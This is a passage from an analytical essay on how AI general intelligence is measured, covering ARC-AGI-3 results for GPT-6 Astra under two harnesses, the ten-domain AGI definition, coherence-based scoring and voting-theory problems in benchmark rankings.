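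The argument applies equally to failures. Developers have long known that changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier give a picture a ridiculous label. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people have blind spots too. We see optical illusions even when we know about them, and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. So they think we can infer as little about a system's overall intelligence from a bizarre failure on one task as from an excellent IQ score.

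Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale seems right for comparisons between very different systems, such as a person, a chess program and a self-driving car, but less convincing for comparisons between language models. They say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly, but the abilities measured by language-model benchmarks correlate strongly. The weight given to each test also matters less than they suggest when one model beats another on every test, because the better model ranks higher under any positive weights. A language model and a person each do better on some tasks, so the weights can decide which of them ranks higher.

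A more basic doubt is whether "general intelligence" means anything beyond a statistical summary. Whether a choice is intelligent depends on the goal. Giving away a queen in chess is usually foolish if you want to win, but it may be clever for a mother who wants her small daughter to win. On this view, there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and settings, and people who speak of a general kind are imagining an ability to solve any problem. It follows that engineers would do better to build systems that are good at particular tasks, such as driving or translating.

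This objection is fair against anyone who treats intelligence as an all-purpose power. But Legg and Hutter's formula defines general intelligence without assuming such a power, and a single skill such as reading can help with many different goals.

### When one number is good enough

People who use a general index can accept most of these objections and still argue that it predicts well enough for their purposes. Zhu tested this on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. For each one, Zhu predicted models' scores from their results on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared with some statistical methods, so a buyer who knew only the average could have predicted the scores almost as well.

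This is good evidence that one dimension is useful. But the eleven benchmarks included the other three work-related ones, so the result doesn't show that academic tests alone would have predicted as well. All twelve also came from the same leaderboard, and none was an actual job.

Ho and colleagues compared their index with the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining many tests probably helps because their peculiarities partly cancel out.

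No single benchmark in the index shares that advantage. For example, Dhar and colleagues found that models' results on ARC-AGI did not carry over reliably to question answering, picking out names and other details from text, or coding problems. A general index is a reasonable guide for tracking progress over several years or shortlisting ordinary chatbots, but a hospital that wants a model to read scans still has to test it on scans.

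## A near-perfect score: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the test that Chollet first published with his definition of intelligence. The testers also reported a 62.7% score for the same model on the same games. The two runs differed mainly in how much of its earlier thinking Astra could still use after each move.

### Why there are three versions

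ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle objects might fall as if pulled by gravity, and in another everything might disappear except the largest shape. Every puzzle has its own rule and the official puzzles are secret, so memorised answers should not help. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, training language models on more text did little to raise their scores. Scores rose sharply once models began to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024 (Maginative, *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*).

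ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, many of which need several steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. At launch, public AI reasoning systems scored below 10%, according to ARC Prize (2025). eWeek reported that OpenAI's o1-pro got 1%, while a panel of people averaged 60%. At the end of the year, ARC Prize (2025) put the best commercial model at 37.6%. The table also includes Astra's results on both versions, taken from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

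| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early best score | About 20% (2020) | Below 10% (March 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Later score | 87.5% (December 2024) | 37.6% (end of 2025) | 30.2% (July 2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

The scores come from different question sets and kinds of systems, so they are only a rough guide to the pace of progress. Still, the first version lasted about five years, the second about eighteen months and the third less than six months.

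ARC Prize suspects that some of the progress on the first two versions came from familiarity with the format. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for them. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which would leave it little to work out during the test.

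Even a very small model can score well through such specialisation. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC puzzles, that solved about 76% of a public set from the first version. A high score on that version is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. The same model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

### How a game works

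ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing happens between moves. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

Players aren't told the rules. The March version of the prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to submit a move. A player might press a key, see a small block move by one cell and guess that she controls the block. She still has to find out what the other keys do, what is dangerous and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols that could help her work this out.

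Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition. Outside researchers can use only the public games, which have 183 levels in all, according to *Schema* (2026). The secret games are harder, and ARC Prize designed them to have little in common with the public ones.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public, who weren't selected for any special skill. Ten people tried each game, with a limit of 30 minutes, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The launch slogan "Humans score 100%" (ARC Prize, 2026) therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the logs that the average tester would score 48%.

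### Scoring by moves

The score for a level depends on how many moves the AI needed:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of moves the AI made and h is the human baseline, the median number of moves among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error earns almost no credit. The paper gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, although the formula as printed allows 132%.

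Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth a weight of 5/15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first four levels but takes twice as many moves on the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 75%. If it never finishes the fifth level, it gets 67%. An AI that beats the baseline on one level can make up for being slow on another, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%.

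The baseline was stricter at launch, when it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize changed it to the median within a month. Both rules exclude people who failed the level, so matching the baseline means playing as well as a fairly successful human.

Only moves made in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for any length of time or simulate a hundred possible moves before each one without lowering it.

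### The two results

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning and shortening long conversations. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers.

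| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

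The 99.9% score is the best of six runs, but picking the best made little difference because the worst scored 96.7%. That worst run used no reasoning effort and still beat the best Standard run by 34 points. With the Standard harness, effort affected scores a great deal, but more effort didn't always help, since Astra did worse at low effort than at none. The harness used for the six runs also cost less than Standard at every setting.

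With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved a game would need much more exploration than people would. Instead, models that worked out a game's rules generally played it about as efficiently as people do.

Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

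OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the official harness. Astra's score on that harness was 62.7%, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### What OpenAI changed in July

OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 29, 2026) describes its researchers' surprise that Sol did so badly at simple games when it could finish Pokémon, and reports two causes.

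The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Retained reasoning, the first setting OpenAI turned on, keeps the earlier reasoning available to the model.

Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A board has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold at most 42 boards. People need about 50 moves for the sixth level of one public game, and a model playing at that pace would no longer have the start of the level in its record by the time it finished. The other setting, compaction, replaces the old material with a summary.

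With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI didn't report how much each setting contributed. With no reasoning effort, the adapter raised Astra's score by 61 points. If Astra produces little private reasoning to retain at that effort level, most of the gain must have come from a fuller record of the game.

### Other harnesses and Claude Opus 5

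Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in the official test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same model's result with an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit saves every board to a log file and lets the model search the log, write short programs and check its ideas before it submits a list of moves. Opus 5 wrote 734 programs over 25 games and completed every level. Strands also reports that Opus 5 scored 100% with a harness from Nvidia.

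Strands compares its 99.95% with the official 30.16% to show how much of a model's intelligence goes unused without a harness. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because Strands' score covers 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the harder semi-private games. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show that high scores on them can mean very little. Strands' agent did not replay moves, but its developers could look at the games while they built the harness.

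A harness that works well for one game can be useless for another. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised the score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0% to 97.1% on one game. On a game the harness's designers had not seen, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting, and predicting where the patrols would go. The human testers had no computer to program and no scratchpad, so ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

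### Is the Standard harness unfair?

OpenAI has a good case that discarding reasoning handicaps its models. It trains them to use their earlier thoughts, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex keep those thoughts by default. The human testers kept their memories too. A person in a similar position to the models would forget everything after each move except a record of recent moves and whatever she had written on a card. Most people would probably score well below the baseline under those conditions, at least until they learned what to write down.

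ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to decide what to keep. The woman with the card would improve with practice, and a general system should also be able to adapt to an awkward interface. Astra did develop a shorthand for its notes, such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to one of the mechanisms. Its notes were more precise than other models' notes, but evidently not good enough in many games.

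Each argument is right about a different ability. The adapter result is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in a few moves, since the people it was compared with could remember what they had learned. The Standard result is better evidence of how well Astra manages its own notes, and 62.7% suggests a weakness there. Comparing models from several companies also requires the Standard figures, because each company's own features may help by a different amount.

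Chollet took a similar position when OpenAI published its July experiment. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The March paper had said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, but it objected mainly to help designed for the games. Neither retained reasoning nor compaction contains anything about the games.

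### Whose score is it?

TNW argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This is a useful warning for developers who connect Astra to different software and expect the same performance. It applies less to ChatGPT customers, because they are buying an assembled system that already includes both settings.

The harness doesn't fully explain the score either. With the same two settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games. The adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, but this required a model that could work out the rules. The score is therefore a result of the model and the adapter together, and anyone who quotes it should name both.

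### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

The adapter result is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of small, closed games at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The semi-private games were secret and differed from the public ones, and nobody told Astra their goals. Luck is unlikely to explain the result, because ARC Prize generally rejected levels that a player making random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

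How much Astra had to learn is less certain. Chollet's formula accounts for what a system knows before it starts, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves in the game. Keeping the games secret doesn't rule out training on similar ones, which could reduce the number of moves a model needs. OpenAI says the two settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this describes the harness, not the training data. The human testers also had prior experience, and some had probably played a lot of video games.

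ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and predictable rules. In the games, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. By contrast, someone who opens a restaurant has to decide what success means, and the same menu may do well one month and badly the next. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

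ARC Prize says it had already made clear at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. If so, it did not change its standard in response to this score. Chollet has also offered a different criterion, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that criterion, a near-perfect score on one test removes one known gap, and any judgment that AGI has arrived depends on how hard people have looked for others.

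### The same model on other tests

Astra's improvement over Sol was much smaller on most other tests. In the table, the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize and the others from OpenAI's launch post.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | Moves needed, compared with people |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | Professional tasks |
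| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | Coding tasks |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | Tasks on a computer, with partial credit |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | Combined score on several benchmarks |

Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but the combined index barely changed. If the games measured a general ability that drives performance everywhere, the index should have risen too. Some of the gain may come from the Standard harness, which could have hidden abilities Sol already had. But Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, still far below Astra, so the harness probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

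Percentages on ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam are not comparable. Astra scored 57.2% on the exam with tools, below the 65.0% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Hardly any human could answer most of the exam's questions, whereas every ARC-AGI-3 game had to be solvable by at least two ordinary people. A score of 57.2% on the exam can therefore represent more knowledge than most people have.

A model's score on a combined index also depends on the version of the index. At the end of September, Astra scored 53, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In November, it scored 57 on version 5 of the index, while another Google model scored 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The move from 61 to 53 to 57 reflects changes in the tests rather than in Astra's ability.

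Astra's lowest score came from GDPx, a test of long work tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, which the research firm SemiAnalysis announced on November 2. Models had up to eight hours per task, and Astra completed 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12%, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered Astra's score by intervening in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and Astra would have come first if those three fields were excluded. But filters can't explain most of the failures, since even the best model completed so little. A system that learns a new game in fewer moves than most people can still fail at most long professional tasks.

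### Later results and a successor

ARC Prize now reports results with both harnesses on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Its separate competition continues on secret games, and a high score there would mean something different. Entries must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), so a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers can't take part.

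In March, before Astra's release, TBPN Digest's *arc prize launches arc agi v3 a game based agentic benchmark* (2026) reported that ARC Prize had started on version 4 and planned a version 5, with roughly one release a year if AI progress justified it. In September ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself. Counting moves would not be enough to measure either, because neither has a fixed endpoint or an ordinary human performance to use as a baseline.

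## Combining many abilities into a profile or a single score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides this into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. Puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI tests belong to just one domain, on-the-spot reasoning, so a model could reason perfectly and still be far from AGI.

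The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to over a century of test results. The model has the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze by eye, at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this model to some extent.

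### The ten domains and their tests

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a kind of task for each narrow ability, with a few examples, but don't supply a fixed test. Anyone can try such tasks on a model and grade the results, though two graders may disagree. They preferred this to a dataset because a model can often solve a particular set of questions without being able to do the task in general. The table gives one example from each domain and the points out of 10 that two OpenAI models earned.

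| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
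| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage quickly or react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
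| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total more than doubled, but the scores for speed, retrieval and storage didn't change. Both models read, wrote and calculated quickly, but neither got any credit for the other seven speed tests. Both lost points for retrieval because they often made up facts. The storage tests include following a formatting rule discussed earlier in the week and recalling the plot of a film shown last weekend. Neither model earned any points for these, because each had to relearn its context in every session.

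In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so it doesn't show the profile of any 2026 model. In the table, GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, so perfect reasoning alone would have raised its total only to 60%.

A score of 100% requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents mastery of everything in the tests rather than a college degree. Their examples include a calculus integral and the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, on which many graduates would lose points. Burnell and colleagues object that existing tests of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such comparisons, it is unclear whether a typical educated adult would score 95% or 75%.

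### A human yardstick for machines

People are the only clear example of general intelligence, which is the main reason to start from a model of human abilities. A machine that lacks an ability nearly everyone has will probably fail at some jobs nearly everyone can do. Psychologists have also spent decades designing tests that isolate individual abilities, which ordinary exams don't try to do.

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model describes how test scores vary among people, and abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines. A person who got full marks in mathematics but could remember nothing from yesterday would be very unusual, so human results are of little help in interpreting such a profile in a machine. Burnell and colleagues expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines. They also point out that machines have abilities people lack, such as measuring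 distance with lasers or taking in text without seeing it.

Some of the human tests seem to measure little that matters in a machine. In one of the speed tests, the machine has to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. This test is worth 1% of the total, the same as planning. The division into domains also affects the score. If storage and retrieval counted as one domain instead of two, and all nine domains had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

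Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. These problems are good reasons to revise the list, but they don't make it useless. A score of zero for long-term memory storage is informative whether the domain counts for 10% or 5% of the total.

### One zero among ten

The total is the sum of the ten domain scores, so a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that adding up the scores makes uneven systems look more general than they are.

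Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90, but its minimum is 0. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is also 0. The system therefore seems close to AGI when judged by its arithmetic mean, but nowhere near it when judged by either of the other two measures.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same case, a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage, as a warning. They say it would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. Strengths can't offset weaknesses at their AGI threshold of 100%, because a system reaches it only with full marks in every domain. How the domain scores are combined matters for lower totals, when people treat 57% as a measure of how far a model has come.

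Fourati averages over a range of rules instead of choosing one. The rules all belong to one family:

M(p) = [ (1/n) × Σ s^p ]^(1/p)

Here s is the score in each domain, n is the number of domains, and p determines how much strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, M is the arithmetic mean. It becomes the geometric mean at p = 0, where a separate formula applies, and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, at p = −1. The final measure is the average of M over this range:

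coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

For the system with nine scores of 100 and one of 0, M is 90 at p = 1, 81 at p = 0.5 and 35 at p = 0.1. M is 0 when p is 0 or less, so the coherence score is about 36. The table compares this system with one that scores 40 in every domain. It also gives Fourati's results for the two OpenAI models.

| Rule | Nine domains at 100, one at 0 | All ten at 40 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
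|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 40 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 36 | 40 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati uses an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57. The geometric mean of 16 is misleading, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage and so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati avoids this result by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would have cut the geometric mean from 16 to 8.

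The coherence score also depends heavily on whether any domain is at zero. Fourati tries raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 and reports a substantial improvement. By the formula, the coherence score rises from 24 to about 55, while the arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points. Even a memory storage score of 1 out of 100 would raise the coherence score to about 36, and a 12-point gain seems too much for such a small difference in ability.

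Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% in two versions, are much closer to the measure's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale. In the same paper, GPT-5.1, a later model, scores 88% on a science test and 94% on a mathematics competition.

The choice of rule can also change which of two real models comes first. On the 17 benchmarks Fourati lists, GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 56.5. The harmonic means reverse the order, with 10.8 for GPT-5.1 and 16.8 for Claude. GPT-5.1 scored only 1.0% on difficult contest mathematics and 3.5% on understanding what is on a screen.

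### When something else can fill the gap

A system that scores 40 in all ten domains gets a higher coherence score than one that is perfect in nine and scores 0 in the tenth. Whether this is reasonable depends on which domain is missing. A deaf person might get no points for auditory processing and full marks for everything else. Her minimum would be 0 and her coherence score would be 36, but nobody should conclude that she lacks general intelligence. She can get most of the same information by reading or signing. If she instead lacked only long-term memory storage, she would need help with almost anything that takes longer than a conversation.

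A strength can therefore make up for a weakness when it provides another way to get the same results. A formula that treats all ten domains alike cannot take this into account. Burnell and colleagues allow for it in one case, saying that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical of machines' workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". One is to put a whole project into a model's context to make up for its inability to remember the project. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails when a task builds up days or weeks of material. Another is to let a model search the web to make up for its unreliable recall of facts. Search can find public facts such as the date of a battle, but it usually can't find what a client said in a private meeting yesterday.

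But people also rely on notebooks and calculators. An assistant that saves notes could answer some of the questions in the storage tests, such as a request for yesterday's grocery list. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and customers use them together. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as was the case with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

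Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a history quiz, its score no longer measures how well it remembers history. Burnell and colleagues say people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools. An employer may not care whether an answer came from memory or a search engine, but should still test the system on cases its tools don't cover.

### Benchmarks as elections

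Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose model A scores 90 in maths and 30 in memory, while model B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, B leads by 65 to 60. If maths counts twice as much as memory, A leads by 70 to about 63. Adding a second maths test with the same results has the same effect, so designers can change the weights without intending to.

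*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others use only the order of the models on each task and rank them by how often they beat one another. This avoids averaging scores on different scales, but adding one model can change the order of the existing ones. In one example, the paper ranks models A, B and C on nine tasks and then adds model D.

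| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| Three tasks | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| Two tasks | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |
| Head-to-head wins | A 10, B 10, C 7 | A 16, B 19, C 9, D 10 |

A, B and C stay in the same order on every task, but A and B are no longer tied. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six, so B takes the lead. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, prevent one voter from deciding everything, and compare two candidates without regard to the others, which the method here fails to do.

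Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages because adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. But averages depend on how spread out the scores on each task are. Suppose A scores 90 and 60 on two yes-or-no tests and B scores 70 and 75, so A leads by 75 to 72.5 on average. Replacing half the first test's answer key with coin tosses would lower A's score on that test to about 70 and B's to about 60. A would still do better than B on the first test and worse on the second, but B would lead overall by 67.5 to 65.

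Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. When the tasks disagreed more about which models were best, changes that should not affect the final ranking could alter it more. This is a problem for any test of general intelligence, because such a test needs varied tasks. But they measured the largest change in ranking that someone could produce, so most ordinary changes will probably matter less.

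The same thing happens when a benchmark combines accuracy with efficiency. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked models by accuracy, response time and answer length, and counted each ranking as one vote. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so majority voting produced no winner. Such circles appeared in 51 of 57 subjects. Averaging the models' ranks avoids circles, but in 44 subjects, adding one model changed the order of two others. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, although Llama 2 was less accurate than every other model.

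Gordienko and colleagues also identify conditions under which majority voting works. One is that the models can be placed in a line, perhaps from fastest to most accurate, so that each measure has a single top model and the others rank lower the farther they are from it. This condition held in every subject for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) had already suggested replacing averages with voting rules and taking users' own preferences into account.

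Some rankings don't depend on how the domains are weighted. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

### Google DeepMind's percentiles

Burnell and colleagues don't have to weight their framework's ten faculties, because they don't combine them into one score. Eight of the faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

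Learning and memory are separate in this list. A system that can't take in a new fact has a learning problem, while one that takes it in and later loses it has a memory problem. The memory abilities include forgetting, because a useful memory must discard outdated information.

In the evaluation, examiners first give the system a wide range of secret tasks that an independent group has checked. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Adding another AI model wouldn't change these percentages, because they compare the system with people.

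Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in any faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. By this standard, most people would have such weaknesses too. If scores followed a bell curve and each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. A system slightly below the median in one faculty may therefore be as well balanced as most people.

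So far the framework has no results for real systems, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a public competition to create tests for it.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Another approach is to rate the tasks before testing the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced 18 scales for rating a task's demands, each with written instructions for assigning a level. The scales cover abilities such as logical and spatial reasoning, and knowledge of fields such as natural science. *Scales++* (2025) describes how the language model GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on each scale.

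Suppose a system can usually handle tasks up to level 4 in quantitative reasoning but only up to level 2 in spatial reasoning. It would probably succeed at a payroll calculation that requires level 4 in quantitative reasoning and level 0 in spatial reasoning. It would probably fail at a warehouse-planning task that requires level 3 in both, however good its arithmetic was. With this method, whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another depends on the task, instead of following one rule for the whole system.

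A task's rating doesn't depend on which people or models have attempted it. A level 3 task stays at level 3 even when every new model can solve it, although examiners will then need harder tasks to tell the models apart. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the ratings help predict success on new tasks and benchmarks. These predictions depend on accurate ratings, and a language model may misjudge a task that seems easy but requires an ability the model lacks.

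### Choosing between a profile and an index

Two systems with the same total score may have very different weaknesses, which a profile shows and a single score doesn't. GPT-5's total is 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, but the profile gives a reason to doubt that GPT-5 would be better at a job that depends on remembering clients from week to week. Developers can also use the profile to decide what to work on.

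Better evidence supports an index's predictions, since Zhu found that a simple average of benchmarks predicted scores on work-like tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. A system that can't plan will probably do badly on long projects, but nobody can yet predict how badly from its percentile.

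An index can also include a margin of error. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a range from 159.0 to 164.9. These ranges overlap too much to rank one model above the other. The ten-domain scores are in whole points and have no margins of error.

Each score in a profile is an average that can hide a gap. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for transcribing speech, two points out of three for its voice, and zero for phonetics, rhythm and music. A court that needs transcripts might therefore find GPT-5 very useful, even though a piano teacher would not.

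## Choosing among definitions when evaluating an AI system

The court and the piano teacher could agree on every score in GPT-5's profile and still disagree about whether GPT-5 is intelligent. Before choosing a definition to settle such a disagreement, it is worth checking whether they disagree about anything besides the meaning of "intelligent".

### Banning the word

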